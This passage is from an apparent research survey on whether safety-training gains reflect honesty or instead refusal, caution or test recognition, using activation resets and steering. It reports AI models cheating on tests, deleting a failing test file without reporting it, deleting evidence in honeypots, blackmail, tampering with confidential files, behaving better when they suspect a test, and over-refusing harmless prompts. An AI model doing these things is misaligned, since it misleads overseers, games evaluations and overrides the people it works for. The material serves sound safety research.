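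*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that misalignment from insecure code usually appears late in training. Stopping early avoided it while keeping 93% of the coding behavior on average. But a checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from a model trained on secure code was not statistically significant, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Under adversarial prompts, one of the two large models misbehaved about as much after early stopping as after full training. OpenAI's toxic persona feature changed with amounts of bad data too small to produce misaligned answers, so a checkpoint that looks safe may also have already changed internally.

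A replication can also fail because the test questions miss the misbehavior. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but they became more discriminatory, by 18% of the largest possible increase. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so these figures could change with another run.

The scoring adds uncertainty too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cutoffs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on strange but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet humor. Unusual data can evidently shift a safety score without teaching the model anything about safety.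 The developer in the opening example should therefore score all the models with the same judge and cutoff, and add a baseline trained on neutral data that is as unusual in style as the safety conversations.

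## Ruling out caution, refusal and test recognition

A safety gain may have nothing to do with honesty, even if it survives every change of format and disappears when the developer resets a direction. Cheating, deception and unauthorized access might all become rarer because the model refuses more, hedges more or recognizes tests more often. If the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its scores are a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use. If it has become more cautious in general, it will also be less helpful with harmless requests.

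### Holding the rivals at their earlier level

For each rival explanation (caution, refusal and test recognition), the developer finds a direction in the model's activations that represents it. The developer then measures how much more the activations moved along that direction during training than in the baseline, and reruns the withheld tasks with the component along that direction reset to its value before training. Any safety gain that remains does not depend on that direction. In an invented example, training reduced the number of coding tasks on which the model cheated from 40 to 25.

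| Components reset (all figures invented) | Tasks with cheating | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 |
| Refusal | 27 | 13 |
| Caution | 29 | 11 |
| Test recognition | 30 | 10 |
| All three | 33 | 7 |
| All three and honesty | 39 | 1 |

The three rival explanations account for 2, 4 and 5 tasks separately but only 8 together, because good behavior on some tasks depended on two of them. Resetting honesty as well then undoes the good behavior on 6 of the remaining 7 tasks. This is better evidence for honesty than resetting honesty alone, because the rivals can no longer explain the difference. Each row also needs its own matched random control.

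The directions may overlap, which complicates the comparison. In the toy model, training moved the average activation from (3, 4, 2) to (2, 3, 2), and the deception component fell from 5.0 to 3.6. If the model is more inclined to refuse when the second coordinate is lower, resetting refusal gives (2, 4, 2). This also raises the deception component to 4.4, undoing more than half of its fall. To avoid this, the developer can reset only the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to the deception direction, which gives (2.16, 2.88, 2) and leaves the deception component at 3.6. However, this version attributes all of the shared movement to honesty, so the developer should also do the reverse and report both results.

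### When refusal explains the transfer

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., September 2026) describes a case in which refusal could explain almost all of the transfer. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda. On three benchmarks covering many kinds of harmful requests, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Those prompts are meant to sound dangerous, so the model would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests. Even so, the researchers conclude that they cannot separate the safety gain from the extra refusals.

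They also made refusals more selective by training on pairs of political requests they wrote, each pair on the same topic, with one request that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. In new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. A developer could add similar pairs to the safety data, retrain, and see how much of the transfer is left.

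A large safety gain can come without this side effect. López-Ávila and colleagues cite results for a related method, ThinkSafe, which cut unsafe answers on the same benchmarks to an average of 5.6% while the model refused only 1.2% of XSTest's prompts. But ThinkSafe trained the model on harmful requests in general, so those benchmarks did not test a withheld category.

Behavioral controls can deal with outright refusals. OpenAI, for example, rescored only the prompts that both of its models answered. But these controls cannot show why a model refuses. The model that refused 74% of XSTest might represent harmless requests as harmful, or it might refuse them without doing so. Only measuring the model's internals would distinguish these two changes.

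### Harmfulness and refusal are different representations

Some evidence suggests that models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. For example, Park and colleagues' direction for hate changed Qwen2.5-7B's judgments of harm but almost never made it refuse. This result doesn't show that a model can refuse without representing harm.

Researchers often find a "refusal direction" by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Since models mostly refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, this comparison mixes refusal with harmfulness. To separate them, the developer needs all four combinations, including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Comparing refused with answered requests that are equally harmful gives a direction for refusal, and comparing harmful with harmless requests that the model treated the same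 way gives one for harmfulness. Prompts like XSTest's supply harmless requests that a cautious model refuses.

A mixed direction can affect answers that have little to do with refusing. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, removed such a direction from three small open models. The models then attributed more mind to chatbots (up 2.28 points on a 0-to-10 scale) and to animals (up 1.62 points). They also claimed more consciousness for themselves, but their scores on social reasoning tests did not change significantly. If resetting a direction like this brought cheating back, the developer could not conclude that the gain came from refusal.

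### Removing refusal training

If safety training worked mainly by making models more cautious, removing its refusals should make every kind of misbehavior more common. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, July 2026) reports results that do not fit this prediction. It assigned AI agents to summarize and log confidential company documents, some of which revealed wrongdoing. Exporting, altering or deleting files counted as misaligned, as did emailing outsiders such as regulators or journalists. The study compared four open models with public versions whose refusal training other developers had removed. The table covers only scenarios that involve wrongdoing.

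| Model | Contacted outsiders, original | Contacted outsiders, refusal training removed | Any misaligned action, original | Any misaligned action, refusal training removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 43.4% | 6.9% | 57.8% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 27.5% | 0.3% | 84.1% | 65.3% |
| Llama 8B | 17.5% | 18.4% | 61.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-Coder 32B | 7.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 64.1% |

In Gemma and Mistral, the rates of contact with outsiders and of misaligned actions overall both fell. In Llama and Qwen-Coder, contact with outsiders changed little but misaligned actions overall became more common, so the increase must have come mostly from tampering with or exporting files. The refusal training therefore seems to have suppressed some misbehavior and encouraged some, in a mix that varied by model. A developer should repeat the refusal reset for each withheld category instead of assuming that one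 result covers them all.

These comparisons are rougher than a reset because the public versions may differ from the originals in other ways. Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its tables, so the direction of the large changes is more reliable than their exact size. An agent that reports a dangerous company to a regulator has broken its instructions but may have done the right thing, so Keluskar and colleagues treat the behavior as a conflict between values.

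Fewer studies have examined caution without refusal, but Vetter and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with a feature for polite uncertainty, which suggests that such caution can matter. The developer could find a direction for hedging by comparing plain and hedged versions of the same correct answer. If safety training moved the model along this direction even on easy coding tasks, where it has no reason to be unsure, general caution would be a more likely explanation of the safety gains.

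### How test recognition changed during training

Evaluation awareness is the rival explanation with the most evidence from model internals, nearly all of it from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. These results concern why models behaved better after training, but none measures a gain on a category of misbehavior that Anthropic deliberately withheld.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the clearest change. The company trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare a snapshot from early in post-training with the finished model. On honeypots and similar tests, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among the ten that had strengthened most. For one set of honeypots, the researchers measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so the increase there cannot simply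 reflect the model's own remarks about being tested. Features barely changed on documents like those used in pretraining.

The same comparison also offers some support for other explanations. The feature that strengthened second most on those honeypots responds to refusals and cautious language. One feature that weakened responds to mystical and often harmful AI characters, and another responds to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Both would be expected to weaken if training had suppressed a bad persona. A developer who looked only for persona features would have found these two and might not have checked for other explanations.

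Anthropic left honeypots out of Claude Opus 4.5's training because it suspected they had made Sonnet 4.5 more aware of being tested. Early in training, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end the two were about equal. Anthropic hypothesizes that teaching a model to think about the motives behind a prompt also teaches it to consider that the prompt might be a test. If so, safety training could increase test recognition even if it contains nothing that looks like a test.

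Anthropic did not find another sharp rise in such features in Claude Opus 4.6. Features for science-fiction AIs weakened on misalignment tests, and features for uncertainty and factual accuracy strengthened on honesty tests. But later models still recognize tests. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, and Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model recognizes tests at significant rates and does not always say so.

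### What happened when Anthropic inhibited it

Anthropic steered its models away from recognizing tests to see whether this recognition affects their behavior. For Sonnet 4.5, it used ten SAE features and four directions from pairs of sentences, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. Without steering, the model said it was being tested in over 80% of 100 honeypots and never took a misaligned action. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model say it was being tested less often. With most of them, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at 0% or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%.

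The table summarizes this experiment and later versions of it. In the automated audits, another AI model leads the tested model through long, varied scenarios.

| Model | Misbehavior increased | Little or no change | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Honeypots, to at most 8–9%; research sabotage, to a few percent | Financial crimes | Ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions on honeypots |
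| Claude Opus 4.5 | Audits, modestly; blackmail, slightly | Research sabotage; framing someone for a crime | Random SAE features had similar but weaker effects in audits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Audits, moderately, with one of four directions | Research sabotage; framing; blackmail; sycophancy | Directions from neutral sentence pairs had much smaller effects in audits |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Audits, moderately | Power-seeking; self-preservation | Directions from neutral sentence pairs had smaller effects in audits |

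These results suggest that test recognition accounted for roughly three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the honeypots over its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of them, and inhibiting the most effective direction brought back 8 or 9 of those 11 points. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, inhibition brought back only a few points. Test recognition may have mattered more on the honeypots because they closely resembled scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training.

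The three-quarters figure is not a true mediated share. Sonnet 4 is a different model, not Sonnet 4.5 before its safety training, and the figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions. Anthropic also subtracted a chosen amount from the activations instead of resetting them to an earlier value, so it may have pushed test recognition below any level the model had before. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on the early version of Sonnet 4.5, misbehavior rose further, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate, so the finished model had also improved in ways that did not depend on these directions.

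The effect of inhibition also depends on the type of misbehavior. In the audits of Sonnet 4.5, inhibition mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic found that cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most in Opus 4.6, and that cooperation with misuse increased most in an early version of Mythos Preview. If test recognition explained a gain on only some withheld categories, a developer would expect it to matter most for those that involve a harmful request.

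### Whether inhibition disturbs the model's judgment

A model that stops suspecting tests may also become less suspicious of other things. The feature for fake or suspicious content responds to false statements and promotes words like "fraud," so weakening it could make the model more gullible. The model might then help a scammer because it misses the scam, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic raises the related possibility that Opus 4.6 recognizes misuse partly by considering whether a prompt is a test. In that case, the same suspicion would also protect real users, and it would be wrong to treat it as only a reaction to tests.

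One of Sonnet 4.5's responses shows how hard it is to tell why a model misbehaves when its test recognition is inhibited. In a honeypot, the model could delete files that proved its own misconduct. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. With a test-recognition direction inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action, or that steering may have weakened its reasoning. In another scenario, the steered model used private data while stating that this violated the rules, so it had noticed them.

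Tests with random directions address part of this objection. If any equally strong disturbance made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, the ten random features should have done so too, and they did not. The results for Opus 4.5 are less clear. Random features raised misbehavior somewhat in the audits, and on tests of deception and sycophancy they sometimes changed scores as much as the chosen directions did. Anthropic concludes that steering itself caused some of the effect. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the company built its control directions from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls match the method used to find the test-recognition directions more closely than random SAE features do.

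A comparison with random directions cannot rule out that the steering damages one particular ability, such as spotting fraud. To check for this, the developer could ask the steered model to point out scams and broken rules, which it should still be able to do. The developer could also apply the same steering to harmful requests from real users, on which the model shows no sign of recognizing a test. If misbehavior rises just as much there, the direction affects the model's judgment of harm and not only its recognition of tests.

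Anthropic also ran the early version of Sonnet 4.5 without steering, ten times on each of the 100 honeypots, and looked at the runs in which the model did not mention a test. The test-recognition features predicted which of these runs would contain misbehavior better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore seem to play some part in the model's unsteered behavior, though they leave most of the variation between runs unexplained.

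Steering against test recognition can also leave some of it in place. On the blackmail test, steering nearly stopped Opus 4.6 from mentioning that it was being tested, but a separate model that interprets activations still found frequent signs of recognition. The low rate of blackmail under steering therefore does not show how Opus 4.6 would act if it believed the situation was real.

### Finding recognition that the model does not mention

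If models recognize tests without mentioning it, discarding the transcripts that mention a test is not enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a way to look for unspoken recognition. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds the activation accurately, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

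They applied this to Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they generated descriptions for 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

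They could not check these readings against what the model believed, so they tested whether the readings changed as expected. Steering toward test recognition raised the readings on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered them. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some differences were small enough to be noise. A developer could use such rewrites to test a safety gain without changing the activations, by checking whether cheating returns as recognition falls.

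The readings work better for comparisons than as absolute rates. If the method wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, and errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts with 50 sampled tokens. It can also miss test recognition. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model openly mentioned a test in, apparently because the randomly sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. The descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in themes that recur across several tokens.

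Anthropic used the same kind of readout on Mythos Preview. After it removed audits that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed test recognition, mostly unspoken, compared with about 0.3% in internal coding work. Some scenarios, including tests of self-preservation, produced especially high rates of unspoken recognition, but the model did not obviously behave better in them than in others. This suggests that test recognition can be common without explaining good scores.

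For reward hacking, recognizing a test may even have the opposite effect. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It broke another test, deleted that test's file and did not report the deletion. Readouts from the tokens around the deletion refer to grading and to a possible penalty, although the model never mentioned either. Anthropic did not check whether these thoughts about grading influenced the deletion. But in a simpler experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Steering its representation of the reward toward a penalty increased how often it gave odd numbers more than steering in a random direction did.

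A model may therefore cheat to satisfy a grader it expects but behave better when it suspects a safety test, so the developer in the opening example should measure these two kinds of recognition separately. If safety training strengthened both, resetting them together could leave the cheating rate unchanged even though each had a large effect on its own.
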